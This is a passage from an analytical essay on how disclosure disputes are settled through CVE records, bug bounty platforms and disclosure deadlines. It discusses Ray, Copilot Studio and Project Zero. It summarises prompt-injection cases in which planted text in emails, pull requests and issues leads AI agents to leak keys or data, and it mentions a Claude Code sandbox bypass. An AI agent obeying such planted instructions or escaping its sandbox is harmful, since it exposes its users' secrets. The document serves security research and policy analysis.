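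Finally, both sides should agree on a pass mark, and on what counts as a successful attack, before anyone sees a result. Brandt's black-text email succeeded in three of ten attempts if success means that the agent obeyed a stranger, but in none if it means that the passport scan leaked. Wherever possible, the tester should check whether a fake scan arrived rather than ask another AI model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

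If a test requires all of about 300 varied attack attempts to fail, passing it would support a success rate below 1% for attacks of that kind. If the test allowed one success, it would need 473 attempts to support the same claim. For a hard boundary, such as Comet's block on files, a single success should mean that the fix fails the test.

The parties also have to count every run. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all 300 attempts of a test, so a vendor that could quietly repeat the test 14 times would have an even chance of passing at least once. Finders can also mislead by publishing only a success, because customers then can't tell whether the attack worked once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Either result proves that the attack still works, but the risks are very different.

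## The CVE system: the Ray and Copilot Studio records

A fair test helps customers only if somebody records the result where they will see it. For ordinary software, that place is usually the CVE catalogue, which security teams and their scanning tools use to learn which products have known flaws. The catalogue also has a written procedure for disagreements, with several levels of appeal, so Brandt might well hope to take the dispute with Tarn there.

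### The steps of a CVE dispute

According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* newsletter (2025), the programme had 469 CNAs in August 2025. Some answer to a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs and settles disputes about their decisions. Google and Red Hat are Roots, and they answer to a Top-Level Root, MITRE, a US non-profit that also runs the programme day to day. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, is another Top-Level Root.

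The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, allow anyone to dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists, the assignment of an identifier, or the content of a record. An earlier policy (CVE Program, 2022) set out the steps. The person disputing a record writes to the responsible CNA with reasons and evidence. The CNA acknowledges this within three business days and decides within another five, unless it needs longer. Anyone unhappy with the decision can go to the Root, which repeats the same steps, and then to the Top-Level Root. After that, a Council of Roots may take the case or decline it, and nobody can appeal its decision.

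The programme revised this policy in July 2025, after participants complained that disputes felt like a "black box".

If a dispute is valid but the CNA refuses to change the record, MITRE or another body of last resort can add a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The tag means that people disagree about the record, not that the flaw is minor or that the programme has sided with the vendor. The tag can be permanent, as three members of the programme's board discuss in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast.

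Rejecting a record withdraws it. A CNA may reject a published record if it decides that no vulnerability exists, if the record duplicates another, or if somebody used the wrong identifier, and it must explain why.

### The vendor as first judge

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to issue a record. If Tarn is a CNA, Brandt has to ask Tarn for a record about Tarn's own agent. If the flaw is already public and Tarn refuses the request or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still private and Tarn denies it, Brandt has to open a dispute, which starts with sending Tarn the evidence again.

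The 72-hour period may also offer less protection than it appears to. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which approves the programme's rules, record a clarification in January that the period is meant to begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor that is still deciding whether one exists has not missed the deadline.

*A CVE dispute* describes the arrangement from the vendor's side. It comes from the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data. The project became a CNA partly to stop outsiders from issuing what it calls "bogus CVEs". In December 2025 it fixed a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate, but decided that an attack was too improbable to deserve a record. The person who reported the bug disagreed and went to MITRE, and the dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in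 May and in June, received much the same answer, and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June.

MITRE was probably right, since an attacker would have needed a web address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow, along with a matching certificate. The project's argument for restraint is also reasonable, because a new record for software installed on billions of devices sends security teams looking for an update. But MITRE took 134 days to rule on a bug that was undisputed and already fixed. It wrote in its decision that it had reviewed both sides' material, but didn't mention running any tests itself. Brandt could wait just as long for a ruling, and Tarn might replace the model twice in that time.

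Finders sometimes win these disputes. At the January meeting, the Board discussed an unnamed vendor that at first did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE and eventually published the record itself. MITRE (2026) describes this as common where a vendor has a "bug bar" and gives identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. When CyberScoop asked about CNAs hiding vulnerabilities, Alec Summers of MITRE pointed to the dispute policy. It is hard to know how often the policy works, because participants handle disputes in email threads, which Board members called difficult to track.

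The best available counts come from runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by Tod Beardsley, a member of the Board. They group records by the year in their identifiers, as of early January 2026.

| Year | Records | Still disputed | Rejected after being disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

Fewer than one record in 200 appears in either of the last two columns. Beardsley says most records may be sound, or disputing one may be so much trouble that few people bother. A study reported by SecurityBrief gives some support to the second explanation. It found that many maintainers fix a reported bug, even one they don't consider a vulnerability, because that is easier than fighting the record. The counts also leave out every finder who asked for a record and never got one. Those are the cases that resemble Brandt's,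 though there may be fewer of them, since MITRE reports that most disputes start after publication.

### How far the rules cover a fix

Under the rules, CNAs should assign identifiers to vulnerabilities, not fixes, whether or not a fix exists. When a fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability, and may then issue a new identifier or keep using the old one. A bypass of Tarn's fix could therefore lead to a second public record or a short addition to the first.

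Brandt has one way to bring the fix itself into a dispute. A record should list the fixed versions of a product, and CNAs should correct material errors. If Tarn's record listed a version as fixed and the attack still worked on it, Brandt could dispute the record's content. Somebody would then have to test the attack, but the rules don't provide a laboratory or access to the vendor's systems, and they don't specify how many attempts to make. Before MITRE publishes a record of its own, it checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical", which presumably means reading what the finder sent in most cases. MITRE also doesn't mediate between the two sides, which is closer to the job of the coordination centre CERT/CC.

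That may be adequate for an ordinary program, but it is much less so for an agent whose behaviour varies between runs.

A rule about imperfect defences makes things harder still for Brandt. It says CNAs should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor has implemented it badly. This suits antivirus software, which nobody expects to catch everything, but it also fits a filter for hidden instructions. Tarn could argue that the black-text email merely got past such a filter.

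Brandt's best answer would be that the vulnerability was always that the agent follows strangers' instructions, and that the filter only partly fixed it. On that view, the bypass doesn't need its own record, because the original flaw is still there and the original record wrongly lists it as fixed. This seems to me the better reading of the rules, but Tarn would be the first to rule on it.

### Ray: a flaw or a feature

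Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many computers. Its record shows what happens when a dispute stays open for years, although Ray isn't an AI agent. In late 2023 researchers at Bishop Fox, Protect AI and elsewhere reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the part of Ray that accepts jobs had no login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run code on the machines behind it.

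Ray's code is public, so anyone could confirm this, and Anyscale never denied it. The dispute was over who was responsible for it. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale called the reported problems bugs, not vulnerabilities. It said that Ray is meant to run the code people submit, and that its documentation told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network. According to Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, Anyscale also accepted that Ray should eventually have a login but postponed the work because it considered it complex and likely to break existing systems.

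Much software is safe only behind a firewall, so the position wasn't absurd. But Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network interface. A vendor can hardly rely on one page of its documentation when another page encourages users to do the opposite. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray did require authentication.

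MITRE issued *CVE-2023-48022* (CVE Program, 2023) on 28 November 2023. The record describes the flaw, includes a note that the vendor considers the report "irrelevant", and is tagged as disputed. CISA later added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A reader who opened the entry could then see both positions and the score, but far fewer people open entries than run scanners.

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using the flaw for months, and called the campaign ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held database passwords, access keys and credentials for OpenAI and Slack accounts. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. In its own post, Anyscale acknowledged that Oligo had evidence of attacks on "some misconfigured" clusters, and released a tool that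 let users check whether theirs were exposed.

Oligo blamed the tag for much of this. Many scanners skipped disputed records, and OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, didn't list this one. A company could scan its systems and get a clean result, yet still have servers that accepted commands from anyone. Oligo stood to gain from this conclusion, because its product monitors software as it runs and competes with tools that only look up records. But the flaw was in fact missing from OSV, whose *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists it and marks it as disputed.

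It is less clear how much harm the tag did. Oligo's earliest sign of an intrusion dates from 5 September 2023, almost three months before there was a record to tag. Nobody has shown how many of the later victims used a scanner that hid the entry. The programme's members must display the tag together with the explanation, but scanner makers outside the programme don't have to, and some of them evidently treated the dispute as a reason to ignore the entry.

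By the second campaign, the major databases now listed the flaw, but a company that found it had no fixed version to install. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's November 2025 account of the campaign, described attackers who had joined Ray clusters into a network that spread by itself. Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand. Researchers had set up some of these as decoys, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is not a count of victims.

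The record's exploitation status is out of date. CISA's assessment, dated March 2024, lists exploitation only as a proof of concept, meaning someone has demonstrated the attack. MITRE updated the record in December 2025, after both campaigns, but the assessment did not change.

### The login that came switched off

Anyscale added a login in Ray 2.52.0, using a secret token, but users had to turn it on. VulnCheck, a CNA that publishes vulnerability research, treated that default as a separate flaw and gave it its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351. Its advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and noted that Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default later.

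At MITRE's request, VulnCheck withdrew the identifier on 2 December 2025, only days after it was issued. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives two reasons: MITRE had decided under the dispute policy that this was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model", and the new record conflicted with the old one.

The second reason is stronger. A missing login and a login that is off by default leave the system exposed in the same way, and two CVE numbers for one flaw would have confused people. The first reason has much broader implications, because it judges the vendor's product by the vendor's own description of safe use. It also fits badly with the decision to keep the 2023 record, which rests on the same security model. If that model were enough to reject one record, MITRE should have rejected both.

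The older record's description and CISA's list of affected products include only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. An installation of 2.52.0 with default settings is just as exposed, but a scanner that matches version numbers against that list could report it as safe. Two weeks after the rejection, MITRE added a note to the old record saying that customers on 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a fix.

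Not all databases followed the ruling. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), which comes from an advisory on GitHub, was still rated critical when OSV last modified it in February 2026. So whether users saw this default setting described as a critical flaw or as no flaw at all could depend on where they looked.

The dispute might go differently today. Under the August 2026 rules, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently documented, and Anyscale would presumably claim that exception. Ray's deployment guide would then matter a great deal, because the documentation has to be consistent. The new rules don't apply to existing records.

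MITRE decided what the CVE catalogue would contain, scanner makers decided who would hear about it, and Anyscale decided whether Ray would have a login. Anyscale added an optional login two years after the first record, and the order of events suggests that attacks on Ray's users put more pressure on the company than the record did.

### Copilot Studio: a headline without a retest

CVE-2026-21520 is a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building AI agents that work with a company's own data. Capsule Security found that indirect prompt injection could make such an agent leak data, a flaw now known as ShareLeak. Microsoft is a CNA, so it handled the record itself. It reserved the identifier on 30 December 2025 and published the entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (CVE Program, 2026), on 22 January. A press article, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt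 injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, dates the patch to 15 January.

According to the article, Capsule found the flaw and reported it, Microsoft patched it, and the details came out afterwards. That sequence doesn't suggest that Capsule repeated the attack on the patched service and got the data out again, although the headline reads that way. Finders normally demonstrate an attack before there is a fix, and "anyway" in the headline may mean only that the data got past safeguards that Copilot Studio already had. Nobody outside Microsoft has publicly confirmed the fix, and neither company appears to have published a dated test of the service after 15 January. Until one does, it would be wrong to cite ShareLeak as a fix that failed.

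Only Microsoft could compare Copilot Studio before and after the change, just as only OpenAI could with ChatGPT. Capsule gets attention from a headline about data escaping, while Microsoft benefits from a closed record. In effect, Microsoft decided that the flaw was fixed, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, though Microsoft at least left a public entry with an identifier.

The Copilot Studio entry is not much help for checking the fix. It has a dash in place of a version number and lists no version at which the problem ends. Taken literally, this means every version of Copilot Studio is affected forever. This is less Microsoft's fault than a mismatch between the form and the product, because customers of a hosted service don't install versions. But the rules allow a record to identify an affected product by date, and "affected before 15 January 2026" would show a customer with old logs which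 weeks to search.

### AI agents in the catalogue

The CVE programme doesn't exclude agents. CNAs must not refuse an identifier only because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and a tag marks records for products that exist only as hosted services. But coverage is uneven. Microsoft's flaw has a record, while Radware listed none for its attacks on ChatGPT, and Forever Security's attack on Claude in Chrome has none.

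One reason may be that the rules mostly recommend a record rather than require one. CNAs *should* disclose a flaw and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act. The second condition can be met even when a vendor repairs its own servers, because some customers would want to search their records for stolen data. It can seem not to apply because they have nothing to install. ShadowLeak would also meet the first condition on most people's understanding of harm.

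A finder can also request a CVE record from MITRE if the vendor is not a CNA and won't request one itself. It isn't known whether Radware tried. A security firm that has already named and publicized its discovery may see little need for a CVE number. Customers would benefit more, since their tools can track a number across products and years.

It is harder to decide what a record about prompt injection should describe. The CVE programme's working group on AI began writing a guide to this in 2025. The CVE Board (2025) reviewed a draft covering prompt injection in October, and the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves. On that approach, an agent that can forward a passport scan on a stranger's orders has a vulnerability, while the model's general tendency to follow planted instructions is a weakness that many products share.

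The distinction is useful but hard to apply under the existing rules. When products are vulnerable because they all rely on another product's functionality, CNAs have to ask whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. Someone who thinks prompt injection can't be prevented could conclude that every agent belongs under a single record, which would be useless to anyone trying to learn whether Tarn had fixed its agent.

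A secure way probably exists, at least for particular harms. An agent without a limit like Comet's block on files would then have a vulnerability of its own, and the record could list the missing limit. This would also make disputes about fixes easier to settle.

### Who runs the catalogue

MITRE describes itself as a neutral third party with no commercial interest in the records, and that is fair compared with Tarn or Brandt's employer. But its work on the catalogue depends on a contract with CISA. Board members told The Record in September 2025 that the US government was one of 470 contributors and did not set the programme's strategy. According to the news site's figures, public money had paid for only about a tenth of the entries it counted, and other organisations had contributed the rest voluntarily.

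But the Board has few ways to check how much influence the contract gives CISA. In January 2026 a member asked again to see the contract, and MITRE's staff said they could not provide it. The Board's members include employees of Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom and CrowdStrike, as well as people from security research. These companies know the system well and also have products in the catalogue. Nothing suggests that this affected the rulings on Ray or curl.

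Capacity may be a more immediate problem than bias. MITRE wrote in 2026 that AI had created "substantial challenges" for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data, and it planned to automate more of its request handling. Even when a finder wins a dispute with a vendor, MITRE puts the request in the same queue as all the others. A body that needs months to rule on a certificate bug from documents is unlikely to run 300 attacks against an email agent.

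In October 2025 the Board discussed what to do about records that stay disputed indefinitely. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let each user decide. The second approach allows for differences between users, since a research laboratory and a bank may run Ray in very different conditions. But it depends on users seeing the record, and in 2024 many of Ray's users were relying on tools that left it out.

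## Bug bounty programmes as judges of their own reports

Most people who find a vulnerability go to the vendor long before they consider the CVE catalogue, often through a bug bounty programme. They can get a quick answer and some money this way. But the vendor writes the programme's rules, decides what each report is worth and chooses its label, usually on a platform that the vendor pays.

### From report to closure

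Suppose Tarn's programme runs on HackerOne or Bugcrowd and Tarn has bought the platform's triage service. The platform's analysts read Brandt's report first and try to reproduce the attack. Bugcrowd expects this to take less than seven business days on average, and encourages customers to decide on a final status within the next 14 days. Tarn decides whether to accept the report, how severe the flaw is and what to pay. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* guide customers on rewards, but customers may make exceptions if they document them.

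Before closing the report, Tarn may ask Brandt for a retest. Under HackerOne's *Retesting*, Brandt would have to say on a form whether the reported vulnerability can still be reproduced, and could add a short summary. Brandt's March email no longer works, so the answer would be no, and Brandt could mention the black-text email only in the summary. Bugcrowd's *Submission Retesting* is better on this point, because it also encourages finders to look for a way around the patch and lets programmes pay extra for one.

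On HackerOne, Tarn would set the fee, which starts at $50, and pay it from its own bounty budget. Sensibly, Brandt would earn the fee whether it reported the flaw fixed or still there, but only if Tarn approved the result. Tarn could reject a finding that the flaw was still there, as long as it explained why. The report would then go back to "triaged", so the rejection alone would not close it. Spread over the 300 attempts needed to support a success rate below 1%, the minimum fee comes to only about 17 cents per attempt.

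HackerOne's own staff do the retest in programmes that pay no bounties but use its triage service. This is the closest either platform comes to an outside check, though the vendor still has to request the retest.

If Tarn doesn't ask for a retest, Brandt may not be allowed to do one. HackerOne tells finders not to retest or probe a vulnerability without the programme's approval. On a literal reading, Brandt broke that rule by sending the old email ten more times. A vendor has reason to worry about strangers testing systems that hold customers' data, but Brandt used a test account. Google, which runs its own programme, marks a bug "Fixed" after one of its security engineers verifies the fix, then invites the finder to check it too. I can't see what an honest vendor would lose by inviting that check.

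### What a mediator can change

If Brandt and Tarn can't agree, Brandt can ask HackerOne to mediate. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* limits this to reports closed within the past three months and to finders with a positive "signal", a score based on how programmes have closed their earlier reports. Vendors therefore help determine who can challenge their labels. HackerOne emails Tarn, asking it to try to settle the matter within three business days, then decides whether to press further. It can do less when a programme doesn't use its triage service, and it takes no requests about the most basic of these programmes.

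According to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, the mediators have worked as security analysts. They can bring in HackerOne's triage staff to correct a report and make recommendations to the customer. It is less clear whether they can reverse the customer's own decisions. In an older copy of its mediation page, HackerOne said it can't "override a security team's assessment". The current page omits that sentence, but HackerOne doesn't claim the power there either. When HackerOne believes a programme has treated a finder wrongly, it may pay the finder from its own Make It Right Fund, though the payment doesn't change the agent.

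Vendors are HackerOne's paying customers, and HackerOne presents mediation to them partly as a way to protect a programme's reputation. It also needs finders to keep sending reports, so it has some reason to be fair to them. HackerOne gives customers a dashboard about the disputes in their own programmes, but neither platform appears to publish how many disputes it handles, how often finders win, or how many retests show that a fix failed.

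Bugcrowd says more directly that the customer makes the final decision on whether to fix an issue, but finders can ask for a review. Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* allows two requests per report, including requests to re-evaluate its status. Bugcrowd's *Making an Appeal on a Submission* describes a trial scheme that lets finders appeal once per report and have a different member of Bugcrowd's triage team review the status, priority or reward. Neither page lists "duplicate" among the statuses a finder can challenge, although the appeal form offers it as a reason. A finder in Manifold's position, whose report was closed because another one supposedly covered it, might not get a review.

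A finder who disputes a decision can also end up back with the programme that made it. GitLab's support staff use *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* to send anyone who disputes a triage decision back to the HackerOne report, and they mention mediation. HackerOne's mediator would then contact GitLab.

HackerOne has much firmer powers over finders. Its *Escalating Code of Conduct Concerns* allows a vendor to complain that a finder published a report without the vendor's consent. HackerOne then decides whether the finder broke its code of conduct and sets any penalty, up to a ban.

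An older copy of HackerOne's *Disclosure* allows automatic publication after 30 days only for reports marked "resolved". Brandt could ask to publish a report marked "informative" or "duplicate", but if Tarn never answered, it would stay private. Bugcrowd likewise keeps reports marked "Won't Fix" under its disclosure terms. The usual reason for secrecy disappears once the vendor has decided not to repair the product. Publishing could still help attackers, but if the report stays private, customers won't know they should switch off the dangerous feature.

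### Guan: three bounties and no advisories

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three coding agents, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. All three work on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. They read proposed changes and problem reports, which outsiders can write, and have access to the secret keys a project uses to reach other services. Guan, helped by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, planted instructions in these changes and reports and got each agent to reveal keys on GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds later details from Guan.

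| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's response | What remained, according to Guan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | The agent could still use tools it didn't need |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt | The agent had the same tools as before |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | Secrets shared a system with an agent reading strangers' text |

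All three vendors confirmed the attack, so the dispute is about how they responded. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", then blocked the command Guan had used to read the keys. Guan says another common command would do the same job, which would make the fix partial. This claim is based on the tool's design, and SecurityWeek reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the change. The claim is fairly easy to check because anyone can see in the tool's public code which commands it blocks.

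Anthropic has a partial defence, because GitHub by default doesn't give a project's secrets to changes proposed from outside copies of it. A project usually had to loosen that setting before a stranger could steal anything this way. But Anthropic itself rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, and a tool that reviews strangers' code for security problems will meet hostile text. The bounty is a poor guide to how dangerous the flaw was, because bounties reflect what a vendor wants to buy. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

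GitHub first closed Guan's report as "informative", saying that the issue was known and that staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with part of Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep these secrets from the agent. The filter was strong evidence that GitHub considered such leaks harmful, and GitHub reopened the report. Guan says GitHub then marked it "resolved" while calling the cause a "previously identified architectural limitation", which is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's definition of "resolved". Perhaps GitHub had blocked the demonstrated attack, but it didn't say so in its published reply, and nobody appears to have published a retest.

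According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the vendors issued a public advisory or a CVE record. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid in November. For the next five months, scanners had no CVE record to match against old versions of its tool. Users of those versions could have learned of the problem by rereading the documentation or noticing the change in the public code, but few people do either, and many projects deliberately stay on one version so that an update can't break their work.

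An advisory could have told customers to update and replace their keys. Guan advises Copilot customers to check problem reports already assigned to the agent for hidden text, which they would only think to do after hearing about the attack. The vendors avoided embarrassment by keeping quiet, and Guan gained attention by publishing, though I don't think that counts against a finding that all three vendors accepted. The Next Web overstates the case when it refers to flaws "already being exploited in the wild", since it gives no example involving these three agents.

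Anthropic has better evidence for its position on another of Guan's reports. Claude Code, its coding agent for developers' own computers, has a network sandbox, which limits the sites the agent can contact. Guan reported a way past it on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company says its own team had already found the flaw, changed the public code on 27 March and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan says the fix came in version 2.1.90.

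Anyone who still has both versions could settle that disagreement in an afternoon. If Anthropic is right, it correctly labelled the report a "duplicate" and owed Guan nothing, but the label only means that someone else found the flaw first. The sandbox had been vulnerable since 20 October 2025, and Guan says that Anthropic neither mentioned the fix in its release notes nor issued a CVE record. Anthropic did get a CVE record for an earlier flaw in the same sandbox, but it names an underlying software library that many Claude Code users have probably never heard of.

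### Too many reports

Programmes have a good excuse for being curt with finders. An engineer may need hours to disprove a convincing report that a language model can write in a minute. Bugcrowd says in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* that submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor reports generated with AI. The curl project suspended its paid bounty in January 2026 after what its creator, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports". The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April.

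Some programmes now restrict who can report. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* explains that the volunteers behind Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, received more weak reports over the holidays than they could handle. They began to require a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, and since February 2026 newcomers without a score have had to contact them on Slack instead. This seems a reasonable way to protect a small team, though it will put off some people with a real flaw to report.

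Better AI has also produced more real findings. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft paid a record of more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 researchers a year earlier. The average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000. In the same week, Apple capped how many bugs a researcher can file.

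Disputed fixes are likely to get too little attention in a crowded queue. Brandt's black-text email works about three times in ten, so a reviewer who tries it twice has a 49% chance of seeing it fail both times. With hundreds of false reports waiting, that reviewer may well write "unable to reproduce" and move on. Brandt could help by supplying logs of every attempt, including the failures, and saying how many tries a reviewer should expect to make.

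### Cathedral: a dispute about severity and conduct

In October 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, tested a bug bounty programme's rules. Cathedral was founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to the government and companies. Its AI agents attacked Anthropic's business systems and got in through flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. Neither side disputed that the way in had been closed.

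The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) relays the Post's story in Chinese. According to this article, Cathedral said that its agents, working under Anthropic's bounty programme, found a route into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies.

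Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access that day.

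The 12-hour figure appeared in headlines, including Fadilpašić's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic says that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both could be true if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when it turned to the other companies' products. But "12 hours after several days of failure" would have given readers a fairer idea of Anthropic's defences.

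Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Logs would do much to settle this, but neither company appears to have published any. Anthropic wrote the rules and also announced that Cathedral had broken them. Cathedral had security tools to sell, and a dramatic story could help sell them.

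The Post asked an outsider to review Cathedral's report, which bug bounty programmes rarely do. The reviewer, Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk everywhere, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

That is useful evidence on severity. It is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about exaggeration, since a problem can be significant without threatening the nation. Stamos does have some connection to the market, because Cognition and Anthropic both sell coding agents. A review of Cathedral's own report also could not show whether Cathedral had left anything out.

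No outside party has publicly tested the repair either. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, then switched it back on. In this case Anthropic was the customer, and it apparently had to rely on the supplier's confirmation.

### What safe harbour protects

The accusation that Cathedral broke the rules matters partly because of safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against finders who follow its programme's rules. Testing somebody else's computer without permission can be a crime. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

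A vendor can promise only that it won't sue. Anthropic could make that promise to Cathedral, but it couldn't waive the rights of the companies whose software Cathedral went through. A finder who follows an attack from one company's product into another's may therefore lose protection, and an AI agent working quickly may enter the second product before anyone notices. The available accounts mention no legal threat against Cathedral, though Anthropic did inform federal officials.

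It can also be unclear what AI research a programme permits, and the same test could be allowed at one company but not at another. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the major developers' programmes and found that Google accepted reports of prompt attacks but excluded jailbreaks, Anthropic took applications for its jailbreak programme, and DeepSeek had no bounty for model vulnerabilities.

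A vendor can also suspend a finder's account without going to court. Someone studying ChatGPT would then have no way to test it. For disputed fixes, safe harbour would have to cover retests after the vendor has closed the report and protect the finder's account during them. HackerOne's rule against unapproved retests works against this. Brandt could have had permission to look for the flaw in March but not to check whether Tarn had fixed it.

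## Google and Microsoft: disclosure deadlines between competitors

If a finder needs the vendor's permission to publish, the vendor controls both the fix and the news about it. The finder can instead set a date in advance and publish then, whatever the vendor has done. Google has done this with its competitors since 2014 through Project Zero, its team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team has often reported flaws to Microsoft, which has also found flaws in Google's products. The two companies' disputes concern ordinary software, but they show how deadlines work when the finder and the vendor are rivals.

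### Two days before the patch

In October 2014 Google privately told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let a program already on a computer gain more control over it. Microsoft planned to fix it in its regular monthly release on Tuesday 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait until then. Google's 90-day deadline passed first, and it published the flaw on Sunday 11 January, according to *When Google Squares Off With Microsoft on Bug Disclosure, Only Users Lose*. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reports that this was the second time Google's Project Zero team had published a Microsoft flaw before the patch.

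Both companies agreed that the flaw was real and that users had no fix yet. They disagreed about whether Google should have extended its deadline for a patch that was two days away. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz of its security response centre wrote that Google's decision "feels less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Betz also argued, without giving figures, that attackers exploit almost no privately reported flaws before a fix is out, and that they do much more damage with flaws published early.

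Google based its case on its researchers' experience of letting vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Project Zero (2019) explains that many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. Waiting is harmless only if nobody else knows about the flaw, and Google had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws as its researchers.

Microsoft's position was self-interested too. In *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), Errata Security accused Microsoft of forcing its own "self-serving" disclosure rules on the industry ten years earlier, when it dominated the security business. Betz wrote that it would be wrong for Microsoft's researchers to put competitors under time pressure and then publish before a fix, but a note under his post listed cases in which Microsoft might issue an advisory about another company's unpatched flaw, such as when the vendor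 didn't respond.

Publishing on the Sunday did Windows users little good, since the patch was finished and scheduled for release. But if Google had moved the deadline whenever a vendor promised a patch, vendors would in effect have been setting it again. The next month, Google compromised by allowing a vendor up to 14 more days if it committed to shipping a fix in that time. By July 2025, vendors had used that grace period to fix 238 of the 1,927 flaws reported since it began, and Google had published 60 without a patch. Vendors had therefore fixed about 80% of the flaws that ran past day 90 within the extra 14 days.

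### A fix that attackers see first

Microsoft reported a serious Chrome flaw to Google on 14 September 2017. Google fixed it that month and paid a $7,500 bounty. In October Microsoft published a detailed analysis that also criticised how Google releases its fixes. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Discloses Code Execution Flaw in Chrome* explains that Chrome is built on public code, where fixes often appeared before users received them. An attacker who watched the code could learn about a flaw while Chrome users were still exposed to it.

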